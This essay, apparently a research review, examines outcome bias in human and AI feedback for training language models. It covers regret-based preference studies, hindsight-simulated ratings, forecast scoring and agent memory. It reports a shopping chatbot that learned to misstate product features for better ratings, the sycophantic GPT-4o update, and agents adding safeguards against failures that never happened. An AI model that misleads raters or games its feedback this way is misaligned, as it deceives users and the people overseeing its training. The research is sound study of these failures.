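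Knox and colleagues argue that developers have been training language models to take the highest-scoring action without describing it that way. In the methods behind ChatGPT and Llama 2, raters compared single replies, and training treated each reply as a complete task, ignoring later turns in the conversation. The system therefore learns to give the reply with the highest score, which is right if the score is an advantage, but if it is a reward, ignoring the rest of the conversation is hard to justify. The distinction would start to matter if developers added up the same scores over a whole conversation, because an arbitrary constant in the reward model could then determine whether the system learned to prolong the conversation or end it.

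## The delivery route: whether raters judge decisions or results

Learning from regret protects a system from luck only if the people who supply the labels judge decisions rather than results. Knox and colleagues collected choices from real people to find out which formula better describes those choices. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and taught them a game in which a delivery van crosses a ten-by-ten grid.

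### Fifty people and a van

The van loses 1 point for each move on ordinary road and 2 on brick. A coin adds a point and a roadblock takes one away. Reaching the destination earns 50 points and hitting a sheep loses 50, and either one ends the trip. The instructions listed these amounts in dollars, and people were told to make the van as profitable as possible. Coins stay where they are after the van passes, so a coin can at best cancel the point lost by moving on ordinary road.

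After some driving practice, each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of short routes. They could prefer either route, call the two the same or say they couldn't tell. Knox and colleagues dropped the "can't tell" answers, and all answers from people who scored poorly on a test of the rules or who ever preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. That left 1,812 choices from 50 people.

Partial return and regret can favour different routes. In an invented example, the destination is five moves away along ordinary road, and three cells with coins lie in the opposite direction. One van drives over the three coins and breaks even, while another drives three cells towards the destination and loses 3 points. Partial return favours the first van, 0 to −3. But the first van has to come back, so it can now finish with 45 points at most. The second can still finish with 46, the best total available at the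 start. The first van therefore has a regret of 1 and the second a regret of 0, so regret favours the second.

People's choices fitted regret better than partial return. The average penalty, calculated as in training a reward model, was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin flip. These penalties correspond to probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50%, so the difference was small and neither formula predicted individual choices well. Some of the misses were to be expected, because Knox and colleagues had designed the map to make bad driving obvious and the best route hard to find. In a separate check of pairs that all had the same difference in points, people still tended to prefer the route that left the van better placed.

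Knox and colleagues then divided the choices into training sets of various sizes and trained a van on each. With sets of roughly 18 to 90 choices, regret produced near-optimal driving more often than partial return. With about 180 or more, both formulas always did, although regret usually did slightly better. Knox and colleagues had collected a second round of choices purely to improve partial return's performance, and without them its vans did worse than vans that moved at random.

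None of this tests how people judge luck, because a given move from a given cell always has the same effect. Regret is therefore the best total available at the start minus the best total still available after the route. Someone who judges only by results, but counts the van's final position as part of the result, gives the same answers as someone who judges the driving. So the study is decent evidence that people look ahead, but it doesn't show whether they would forgive a good decision that went wrong. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way in games of chance, and that training or the design of the interface can influence which way they judge.

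### Teaching raters what to judge

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested that suspicion with the same delivery game. They tried to steer some raters towards partial return and others towards regret, and left a control group alone.

In the first experiment, raters saw each route's points or its regret but were not told to use the figure. In the second, raters learned to calculate one of the two quantities, practised on 12 pairs with feedback, and then labelled 50 more without help. For simplicity, the regret group calculated the "biggest possible final score", which ranks routes from the same starting point in the same order as regret does. The third experiment repeated this training, then moved raters to a new game about a spaceship. The fourth changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do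 you prefer?", and the other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table gives the percentage of choices that agreed with each formula, for raters in the control group and for raters steered towards that formula.

| What changed | Raters per group | Partial return, control | Partial return, steered | Regret, control | Regret, steered |
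|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures on the screen | 39 to 43 | 48.6% | 75.3% | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| The question only | 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | 69.9% | 68.7% |

In all four experiments, the control groups agreed with regret more often than with partial return, which supports the earlier study. Steering raters towards partial return always worked. Steering them towards regret worked in the first two experiments but had no measurable effect on choices in the other two. This may be partly because raters were already fairly close to regret and could not shift much further. Effort also seems to matter. In the spaceship experiment, raters who had learned the regret method rated their own skill at it 4.6 out of 7, against 6.0 for partial return, and found it harder to concentrate. Yet they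 agreed more with the principle they had learned (6.6 against 4.8).

The fourth experiment would be the easiest for developers to copy, but its result is a little discouraging. Asking raters about immediate outcomes shifted their choices, while asking about decision-making did not. A similar instruction that Baron and Hershey gave students in 1988 did not remove the bias either. However, each group had only nine raters, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues excluded 33 of the 60 people they recruited for this experiment, mostly because they had not understood the game or were not paying attention.

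Steering raters towards a formula usually improved the vans' performance too, when the learner assumed the same formula. The exception was training raters to use partial return. Those raters had seen few pairs in which one trip ended early, and without such pairs, labels based on partial return don't show whether a longer trip is good or bad in itself. Adding 50 artificial labels for such pairs greatly improved the vans' performance.

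### Adding chance to the game

In a follow-up experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added luck by putting tunnels on the map. A van that entered one tunnel came out of another at random. Entering a tunnel was a good choice far from the destination, where an unlucky exit would not set the van back much, and a bad choice close to it.

With chance in the game, judging the driving and judging the result come apart. To describe raters who judge the result, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the change in expected return, which is the points earned on the route plus the van's prospects at the end of it, minus its prospects at the start. In terms of the quantities that Knox and colleagues had defined earlier, this comes to

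change in expected return = luck − regret

A rater who follows this formula rewards a van for a lucky exit from the tunnel, while one who follows regret judges only whether entering it was wise.

Choices in the control group agreed with the change in expected return 67.8% of the time and with regret 65.9% of the time, which is too close to tell which formula people were using. The two formulas can disagree only about pairs in which at least one van enters a tunnel, so pairs without tunnels shrink any difference between their agreement rates. When people were asked which path reflected better decision-making, their choices agreed with regret 61.2% of the time, less than in the control group, though the drop could easily be chance. A third group was asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which was supposed to draw attention to results, but by the penalty measure the question moved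 people significantly towards regret.

With ten raters in each group, the experiment could have missed a sizeable effect, so it doesn't rule out that the wording matters when luck is involved. It does suggest that researchers are not yet good at predicting how a question will affect ratings. Because the experiment varied the question and not the exit that raters saw, it did not measure how much a bad exit lowered their opinion of the choice to enter.

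### What the rater thinks the agent can do

The standard formula for regret assumes that the agent will act as well as possible in the future, but raters may expect mistakes. Suppose the van can take a short route that passes close to a sheep and finishes with 46 points, or a longer one that stays clear and finishes with 44. A perfect driver should take the short route. But if the van might swerve into the sheep and finish with about −50, the long route is better once the chance of a swerve exceeds 2/96, or about 2%. A rater who has seen the van make mistakes could sensibly prefer the long route. A learner that assumes perfect driving would wrongly infer that the rater dislikes something about the short road itself.

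Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues mention a model by Henrik Marklund and Benjamin Van Roy (2024) that drops this assumption. Raters in that model use their own estimate of what will follow a clip, which may differ from what would follow if the agent acted perfectly. This is more realistic, but the learner must also work out what raters expect, because the same label can now reflect what they want or what they expect.

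A rater's beliefs about the agent also affect what the rater counts as luck. A rater who thinks the van can detect where a tunnel leads will treat a bad exit as a bad choice, and would be right to if the van could. In Baron and Hershey's terms, the rater is guessing at the Actor Information. People who label an AI system's behaviour often don't know much about what it could detect or predict, so a lower rating after a bad result may be a reasonable inference from mistaken beliefs about the system.

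Some raters also think about what their answers will teach. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies by Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool (2024 and 2025), which found that people change their judgements when they believe they are training a system, and sometimes override their own view to teach it a norm. Such a rater might mark down an unlucky van to make it more careful, even though they know it chose correctly.

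### Two decisions with two results

Most people who compared the two mothers in the bath story blamed them equally. Raters of AI systems also usually compare two things at once, but this mostly doesn't give them the same protection from outcome bias, because they make a different kind of comparison.

Readers who see both stories can notice that Anna and Beth did the same thing. But a rater who compares two routes, or two pieces of medical advice, sees different decisions with different results, and cannot tell from the pair how much the difference in decisions contributed to the difference in results. To find out, the rater would have to know how each decision could have turned out, as would a person judging a single case.

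Differences in results that are due to luck also tend to favour the same option. In the earlier example, a riskier operation succeeds 55% of the time and a safer treatment succeeds 95% of the time, but the operation is the better choice. If raters see one patient for each, the results differ in about 46% of pairs. In 94% of those pairs, the patient who had the safer treatment does better, so a rater who leans towards the better result will lean towards the worse decision.

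Comparing two clips might add a second influence on ratings, because each clip shows what happened to somebody who chose differently. In the 1988 roulette experiment, what the rejected option would have paid also affected students' ratings. A gamble that lost may look worse beside a safe choice that succeeded than it would alone. None of these studies tested this with clips, so it is only a guess.

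Developers could copy the bath story more closely by including some pairs in which the agent makes the same decision both times and only the result differs. The correct rating would be a tie, and every preference for the lucky version would be a sign of outcome bias. Such pairs would work best as a test of the raters, and would be useful as training data only if developers kept the ties.

### Correcting labels afterwards

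If raters can't avoid the bias, developers might try to remove it from the labels later. The simplest remedy is to ask more people, which works well for mistakes that people make independently. If each rater has a 60% chance of picking the better option, a majority of five picks it 68% of the time and a majority of 101 picks it 98% of the time. But if a shared bias gives each rater a 60% chance of picking the *worse* option, the majority of 101 picks the worse option 98% of the time.

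Length is a well-documented example of a shared bias. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) cites findings that people chose the longer of two answers 56% to 63% of the time across public datasets, and that reward models trained on these choices amplified this mild preference into a strong link between length and reward. The paper's remedy is to measure how the trained model changes when each pair of answers is given more or less weight, then adjust the weights and retrain. This approach suits length because length is easy to measure. To correct for luck in the same way, developers would need a record of how each decision turned out and how likely that outcome was.

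Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use a language model to decide which labels to trust. Their reward model predicts choices with the usual formula, plus a number β that says how reliable a comparison is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1+exp(−β(rA − rB)))

Most methods use one β for every comparison. Horter and colleagues set a separate one for each, based on the language model's estimate D of the probability that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias:

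β = 1/(1+exp(−k(θ − D)))

On the larger dataset, k was 30 and θ was 0.4, so β drops sharply from near 1 to near 0 as the estimate passes 40%. A comparison with a 20% estimate gets a β of 0.998 and counts nearly in full. One with a 60% estimate gets 0.002, which keeps the predicted probability close to 50% whatever the scores are, so the comparison hardly changes the scores.

Horter and colleagues simulated the raters. They took questions with a known correct answer and a known biased one, and marked the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one. A language model trained on these labels in the ordinary way answered only 1.8% of test questions correctly, compared with 42.4% before this training. With the adjusted weights, it reached 67.6%. But real labels seldom come with a known correct answer or a known biased one.

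Outcome bias was not among the biases tested. The smaller dataset covers eight, including anchoring and the sunk cost fallacy. The larger comes from Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, who chose 30 biases mainly by how often research on management mentions them. Hindsight bias is on their list and outcome bias is not. (Horter and colleagues left out stereotyping and used the other 29.)

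The omission matters because the method depends on how well the language model recognises each bias. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the model recognised more than 85% of the time, but by one point at most for the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time. The judge may also be biased in the same way. Malberg and colleagues found hindsight bias in all 20 of the language models they tested, although those models are now old.

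Outcome bias would probably be among the harder biases to spot. In most of these tests, the mistake is visible in the chosen answer. Someone who thinks a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller has made an error of logic, whatever their reasons. But a rater who prefers the safer treatment after the operation has failed may be biased or may be right, and the label is the same in both cases. The judge would have to know the odds and work out which decision was better to tell the two apart, and if it could do this reliably, it would hardly need the rater.

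Lowering the weights of biased labels also cannot supply information that the labels never contained. In the earlier example of a gamble that usually wins 1 and occasionally loses 100, raters who compare results always prefer the better result. A perfect detector would flag all their labels and leave the reward model with nothing to learn from. A detector that flagged only the labels favouring a lucky gamble would leave only the labels from gambles that lost, and the model would learn never to gamble, even when gambling was wise.

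Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks being paternalistic, but say they do so only where long-running psychological research has shown that people choose less rationally. That defence is weaker for outcome bias than for errors of logic, because most of Aiyer and colleagues' participants said that outcomes *should* count when judging a decision. Giving their labels less weight would therefore override a standard they hold, not just correct a mistake.

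Another approach is to ask raters for their reasons. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang et al., 2026) trains a reward model on preferences together with stated reasons, so that it relies less on features that just happen to accompany the preferred behaviour. It reports up to 1.5 times the accuracy of other methods when conditions change. This should help when raters know why they chose, but people influenced by an outcome often don't. The Dutch supervisors who gave unlucky trainees lower marks wrote almost entirely about the diagnostic process, so a reward model that learned from their comments would have treated the bad luck as bad reasoning.

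### An experiment that would settle it

Psychologists have randomly assigned outcomes and measured ratings, and computer scientists have trained reward models on people's choices. None of the studies of raters described here did both. A study could do both with only a few changes to the tunnel game.

Raters would learn the odds of every exit, then compare a van that enters a tunnel with one that stays on the road. A computer would draw the exit at random, so some raters would see the van come out near the destination and others far from it. A third group would see only the van entering the tunnel. Any difference between the first two groups would be due to luck, since the decision and the odds would be identical. If a good exit raised the share who preferred the tunnel from 45% to 55%, about 390 independent labels in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting it. The experiment would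 need more labels if each person supplied many of them, because one person's answers tend to be similar.

The researchers would then train one reward model on labels from people who saw exits, mixed in the proportions in which they occur, and another on the same number of labels from people who saw none. They would train a van on each model and compare the vans' average points over many new trips. The map would need some tunnels that usually help but are bad on average, and some that usually disappoint but are good on average. Without them, a van that had learned to prefer tunnels that usually help would make the same choices as one that had learned to prefer tunnels that are good on average, so the comparison would not reveal the bias.

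Asking raters to estimate the odds after they choose would show whether the exit distorted their memory of the risk or affected their choice directly. Repeating the experiment without telling raters the odds would show how much more they rely on results when results are real evidence. If the two vans drove equally well even though the labels clearly differed, developers could worry less about outcome bias in tasks like this one.

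## The shopping assistant: when raters should see the result

Hiding results from raters protects their labels from luck, but it leaves them dependent on what the system tells them. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies a chatbot that advises shoppers and is rewarded for how satisfied they are at the end of the conversation, before anyone has tested the product. The chatbot learns to exaggerate what the products can do. Most of this exaggeration disappears when raters respond after a simulated purchase instead. This result is the strongest argument against hiding outcomes from raters.

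### Satisfaction before anyone tests the product

In the main experiment, a shopper chooses between three products of one type, such as televisions, and needs a particular feature. The chatbot sees a table of prices and features, some of which the table leaves unspecified. The shopper cannot see the features and has to ask about them. Liang and colleagues score the result by its "true utility":

- 0 if the shopper buys nothing;
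- −1 if the shopper buys a product that lacks the required feature;
- the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, if the product has the feature.

One shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, which gives a very sharp picture. Options A ($1,860) and C ($1,438) have it, but the table doesn't list the resolution of option B ($1,010). Buying C scores 1, and buying A scores 1,438/1,860, or 0.77. A chatbot trained on immediate satisfaction told the shopper that B had 8K resolution, and the shopper bought B.

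The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small language models. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shopper. It talked to the chatbots of two stores, decided what to buy and chose the store whose service it preferred. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 of these comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation, and tested the chatbots on 1,200 other scenarios. They repeated the process for advice on restaurants and online courses.

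During training on immediate satisfaction, ratings rose while true utility fell. In one run, Llama-2-7B ended with an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its average true utility was −0.71, which is worse than if shoppers had bought nothing.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, later examined what the trained chatbots claimed about the cheapest product. Before training, Llama-3-8B said that the product had the required feature in 11.8% of cases where the table showed it did not, and in 20.9% of cases where the table did not specify. After training on immediate satisfaction, these figures rose to 67.9% and 84.5%. The model had mostly stopped reporting the facts, though its own probability estimates suggested that it had not become much more confused about them.

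Something similar may have happened with ChatGPT. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and encouraged impulsive actions, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the few users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it. Several other changes may have contributed, so this case doesn't isolate the effect of immediate feedback. But in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admits that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promises to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight.

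*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence from conversations in which the AI assistant Claude might distort users' beliefs, values or actions, for example by writing a personal message for a user to send word for word. Among rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of such distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users who sent these messages later regretted it. The study did not follow the same users from rating to regret, so it does not show how often approval turned into regret.

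### Rating a simulated purchase

A shopper who rates the advice at the end of a conversation has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess. Suppose the cheapest television lacks 8K resolution. If the chatbot says so, the shopper expects a utility of −1 from buying it. If the chatbot falsely claims that it has 8K resolution and the shopper becomes 95% sure that it does, the expected utility rises to 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.90, which improves the rating even though the television is the same.

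Liang and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), replaces the shopper's guess with an outcome generated by a language model. The rater learns whether the product has the required feature before judging the service. The simulator must work from the facts about the product, not the chatbot's sales talk. The rater then sees that the television lacks 8K resolution, whatever the chatbot claimed, so the false claim no longer improves the rating.

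The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B under two training algorithms. PPO trains the chatbot to score higher on a reward model, as in ordinary RLHF, while DPO trains it directly on the preferences.

| Algorithm | When the rater judges | Simulator | Average rating | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Before the outcome | None | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After the outcome | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
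| PPO | After the outcome | The chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | Before the outcome | None | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After the outcome | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Even the less accurate simulator made true utility positive. The improvement is large, though 0.18 is much closer to the utility of buying nothing than to that of the best possible purchase. Training on simulated outcomes also improved results on several tests of truthfulness unrelated to shopping.

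Liang and colleagues then asked 200 people to use the Llama-3-8B chatbots in ten shopping scenarios. Half used one trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained with hindsight. The participants rated the service from 1 to 5, learned whether any product they had bought met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and a return counted as regret.

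| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings barely differ, so a developer who collected only those would have had little reason to prefer the more honest one.

People took part in these tests, but language models supplied all the feedback for training. Liang and colleagues checked their simulated shopper against people in ten scenarios, with 30 participants in each. It preferred the same store as the majority every time, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. With only ten scenarios, though, it would match the majority every time in about one check in twenty even if the true rate of agreement were 74%. The check also did not measure whether people and the language model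 react the same way to bad luck.

The simulator can be wrong too. Liang and colleagues point out that the chatbot has no incentive to distort the simulator's beliefs, because its answers do not affect them. But the chatbot can still learn to exploit existing errors. If the simulator usually assumes that unspecified features are present, the chatbot will earn good ratings by recommending products with incomplete descriptions. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that if an evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, a sufficiently capable agent will learn to predict the evaluator's judgement, including the mistakes, instead of telling the truth.

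### Is a missing feature bad luck?

RLHS recommends showing raters the result. This is mostly compatible with the evidence on outcome bias, which shows that results can distort judgement, because the result can also reveal information that the chatbot had but the shopper lacked. Baron and Hershey call this Actor Information. If the chatbot's table says that a television lacks 8K resolution, a shopper who discovers this learns that the chatbot's claim was false, and is right to lower the rating. Judging by results makes sense here for the same reason that it makes sense to pay by results when effort is hidden.

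Raters could learn the same thing without seeing any result if they could check the chatbot's claims against the facts in its table. Where such a table exists, this is a better remedy, because it shows raters what the chatbot knew without letting luck affect their ratings. Many real questions have no table, and then the result may be the only way to catch a false claim.

Unspecified features are a harder case. Seeing the result can help raters catch a false claim, but it can also lead them to mistake a lucky guess for knowledge. If a chatbot guesses that a television has 8K resolution and happens to be right, it has still given bad advice, but a rater who sees only the successful purchase will probably approve.

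Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Hindsight*, give a formula that separates two reasons why an agent may be unable to predict a result. Let y be 1 for success and 0 for failure, let s and a be the situation the agent saw and the action it took, and let c be what the evaluator knows but the agent did not:

Var(y given s, a) = average of Var(y given s, a, c) + Var(average of y given s, a, c)

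The first term on the right is the randomness that remains even with the evaluator's information, and the second is the uncertainty that this information would remove. If half of the televisions with an unspecified resolution have 8K, the total is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. All of it belongs to the second term if the evaluator can read the full specification. For a television that the table lists as lacking 8K, the total is zero, so the chatbot has enough information to predict the result.

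Zhang and colleagues observe that training on results alone treats a lucky guess and a confident success alike. They ask the model, before it sees the result, whether it expects to succeed. By default, training then gives double weight to attempts where the prediction was wrong. On science questions late in training, 34.2% of the answers that the ordinarily trained model expected to be right were wrong, compared with 23.9% for the model trained with the new method. This method suits questions with a definite answer. Where chance matters, it would also give double weight to failures caused by bad luck, since an agent with a 98% chance of success is right to expect success but will still fail 2% of the time.

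### One refrigerator or a thousand

A missing feature shows up as soon as the shopper turns on the television, but other results take longer. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from stopping a simulation early shrinks exponentially as the simulation gets longer. If each step is worth between 0 and 1 and counts 10% less than the step before, the steps left out are worth at most 3.1 in total when the simulation stops after 10 steps, and about 0.05 when it stops after 50. But a longer simulation also leaves more time for luck to affect the result.

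In an invented example, a café owner asks an honest assistant which refrigerator to buy. Model A costs $900 and has a 2% chance of breaking down in its first year, while Model B costs $800 and has a 10% chance. A breakdown costs $2,000 in repairs and spoiled food. The average total cost is $900 + 0.02 × $2,000 = $940 for A and $800 + 0.10 × $2,000 = $1,000 for B. The assistant states these odds correctly and recommends A, which is sound advice.

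Two in a hundred simulated purchases of A will end in a breakdown and a bill of $2,900. A rater who knew the odds and still marked down the advice to buy A would be showing outcome bias. Successful purchases can mislead raters too. If raters see one simulated result for each refrigerator and prefer the lower bill, they will choose B about 90% of the time, because B is $100 cheaper unless it alone breaks down. This is the same distortion that made a gamble with a rare disaster look attractive, and it would train the assistant to recommend the worse refrigerator.

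In theory, RLHS avoids this by sampling outcomes repeatedly so that luck averages out. But Liang and colleagues trained on comparisons, and, as with the gamble, comparisons don't record the size of the bill. The problem hardly arose in their shops because whether a product had the feature didn't depend on chance once the shopper had bought it.

One solution is to have the simulator run each purchase many times and show the rater the average cost and the number of breakdowns before asking for a preference. With 100 runs, B would still look cheaper about 14% of the time. With 1,000 runs, this would fall to about 0.2%, and the rater would see roughly 20 breakdowns for A and 100 for B. The rater would then judge the odds the buyer faced instead of one buyer's luck. The averages still depend on the simulator's accuracy, though, and will miss any danger it leaves out.

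The simulator could also subject both refrigerators to the same chance events, such as power surges. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, tried this with an AI agent that uses software tools. Within each training group, all the agent's attempts at a task faced the same schedule of random faults. The agent's final success rate was 5.1 percentage points higher on average than with separate schedules, but the experiment missed its preregistered target for learning speed. Sakib also gives an example in which sharing chance events makes training noisier.

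In the refrigerator example, suppose that anything that breaks A would also break B. Sharing luck then reduces the noise in an average over 100 runs, lowering the chance that the average is misleading from 14% to 9%. But it doesn't help raters who see only one run, who now prefer B 92% of the time instead of 90%.

### Scoring forecasts against real events

Real results arrive one at a time, and nobody can rerun an election a thousand times. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, nevertheless train a language model on such results, by rewarding it for the probability it gave beforehand instead of for being right. The reward is the log score, where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

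reward = y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)

This is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the highest average score only by stating the probability it believes. The table shows this for an event with a 70% chance.

| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 70% | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |
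| 90% | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.76 |
| 99% | −0.01 | −4.61 | −1.39 |

The forecaster who says 90% beats the honest one seven times out of ten, but loses so much on the other three that the honest forecaster does better on average. Under some other plausible rules, honesty doesn't earn the most. If the reward were the probability given to what happened, saying 70% would earn 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while saying 100% would earn 0.70.

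The Brier score, another proper rule, makes the role of luck easier to see. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, so lower is better. If the true chance is q, the average score is

average Brier score = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first part is luck, which no forecaster can avoid, and the second is the forecaster's own error. At q = 0.7, an honest forecast averages 0.21 and a forecast of 90% averages 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25.

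Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open language model, on 5,120 yes-or-no questions about news events. The model saw only articles published before a cutoff date. A second language model, which never saw the forecasts, used later articles to determine what happened. On 293 separate questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, training improved the Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179. The untrained model was barely better than always saying 50%, which would have scored 0.25. The typical gap between the model's stated probabilities and how often events happened fell from about 22 percentage points to 10. The trained model also beat an untrained model with seven times as many parameters, which scored 0.211.

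During training, the model made four forecasts for each question, and the algorithm rewarded each according to how far its score was above or below the group's average. All four forecasts were for the same event, so this removed much of the noise from surprising results. A single result can still reward the wrong forecast. Suppose the true chance is 70% and the forecasts are 70% and 90%. The 90% forecast scores 0.13 above the average of the two if the event happens and 0.55 below if it doesn't, so the 70% forecast earns more over many questions.

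That advantage depends on keeping the sizes of the gains and losses. Some versions of the algorithm also divide them by the spread of the group's scores. With only these two forecasts, each would then gain or lose exactly 1 point, and the 90% forecast would come out ahead because it scores higher seven times out of ten. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, leave out this division to preserve the scoring rule's incentives. They also compared five proper rules, which produced different forecasters. Calibration error was 0.110 before training, 0.043 after training with the log score, and 0.095 after training with a rule that concentrates on forecasts near 50%. Most of these comparisons used one training run per rule, so some of the differences may be chance.

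Other developers applied the idea to agents that look for their own evidence. *FutureWorld* (2026) trained agents on real outcomes for eight consecutive days, and their accuracy generally improved. *AlphaBet* (2026) uses proper scores for agents that update their forecasts over several dates. But a proper score measures only the final probability, while training usually applies that score to all the reasoning that led to it. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that rewarding a model on a single realised outcome can therefore teach it reasoning that merely rationalises what happened.

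A shopping assistant could be trained in a similar way if it had to state the chance that a product would last. Suppose one assistant honestly says refrigerator A has a 98% chance of surviving the year, and another exaggerates and says 99.9%. The exaggerating assistant would score slightly better if the refrigerator survived, but if it broke down, the exaggerating assistant would score −6.9 and the honest one −3.9. The honest assistant would have a better average score, −0.10 compared with −0.14, but breakdowns are so rare that it would take roughly 400 sales for its expected lead to reach twice the standard error.

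## The unlucky tool: outcome bias in AI judges and agents

Language models now supply many of the ratings that people once gave. Developers ask one model which of two answers is better, then use its verdicts to test or train another. In Liang and colleagues' shopping experiments, language models supplied all the training feedback. Some AI agents also learn from their own results, without a rater. After a task, the agent saves a short lesson about what went well or badly and reads it before the next similar task. Luck can distort both kinds of feedback. A judge that rates decisions by their results passes this bias on to the systems it helps train, and an agent that mistakes bad luck for a bad decision may save a wrong lesson for later tasks.

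### Lessons from a chance failure

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether agents do this. The experiment used 256 invented tasks, such as exporting sales records or sending invoices. Each task had two tools that did the same job at the same cost, and a log of how often each had worked in its last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool had succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%.

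For each task, Nakayashiki wrote four short accounts of a previous run. The agent chose either the better or the worse tool, and the tool either worked or gave a temporary error. A language model read each account and wrote a lesson from it, following the instructions of ReasoningBank, a published memory system for agents that treats successes and failures with separate instructions. A new session of the same model then prepared for the next run. It received the log, the result of the previous run and one saved note, and named the tool it would call first. Eleven models gave 90,084 answers in all.

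One failure is almost no reason to switch tools. In a sample task, the better tool had worked in 202 of 240 runs (84.2%) and the worse one in 145 of 240 (60.4%). One more failure lowers the better tool's rate to 202 of 241 (83.8%). Nakayashiki chose the numbers so that the better tool would stay clearly ahead after any single result.

The table gives the share of answers that named the worse tool, averaged over the eleven models.

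| Previous run | Lesson from that run | Lesson from the opposite result | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better tool, worked | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Better tool, failed | 11.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Worse tool, worked | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Worse tool, failed | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Models almost always stayed with the better tool if they knew about the failure but had an irrelevant note, or if they had the lesson from the failure but learned that the previous run had worked. Their choices changed much only when they both knew about the failure and had the lesson. Nakayashiki did not test a note that repeated the failure without drawing a lesson, so some of the effect may come from reading about the failure twice.

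In one example, Qwen 3.8 Max read about a failed backup and wrote that if one tool fails, the agent should immediately try the other *in the same run*. At the start of the next run, before anything had gone wrong, the model cited this advice and chose the worse tool. Here the model misapplied reasonable advice, though in other cases the advice itself may be wrong. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, wrote after a similar failure that such failures were to be expected in "roughly 1 in 8 runs" and that future runs should keep the same tool.

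At the sample task's rates, naming the worse tool 11.6% of the time would lower the next run's chance of success from 84.2% to 81.4%. The loss is small for one run, but a saved lesson can affect many runs.

### When a failure might mean something

In half of the tasks, the log included a sentence stating that failures were independent, one-off events. The lesson's effect was 4.2 percentage points in these tasks and 18.1 points in the others, after subtracting the tiny change that the failure caused when the note was irrelevant. Without the sentence, the failure could be a sign that the tool had broken and would fail again.

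That suspicion would have to be fairly strong to justify switching. For example, if a broken tool fails every time until someone repairs it, then at the sample task's rates the worse tool becomes the better choice only if the chance of such a fault was at least about 6% before the failure. The models had read that both tools were operational that day and that the log had been stable for months. Nakayashiki nevertheless counts only the 4.2 points as clear error, which seems fair. In both halves, though, the lesson contained only observations already available to the model.

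Lucky successes had almost no effect. After the worse tool happened to work, models named it 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with an irrelevant note. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro showed a noticeable difference, choosing the worse tool in 8 of 256 tasks with the lesson and in none without it.

ReasoningBank's instructions may explain why failures mattered more. After a failure, the model has to work out why the run failed and how to prevent a repeat, which presupposes that something needs fixing. Nakayashiki cites a 2026 study by Su Wang and colleagues in which AI systems added safeguards against failures that had never happened, partly because their instructions were written as if there had been some. But the accounts also differed in that only the agent that chose the better tool gave its reason.

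### Differences between models and two new instructions

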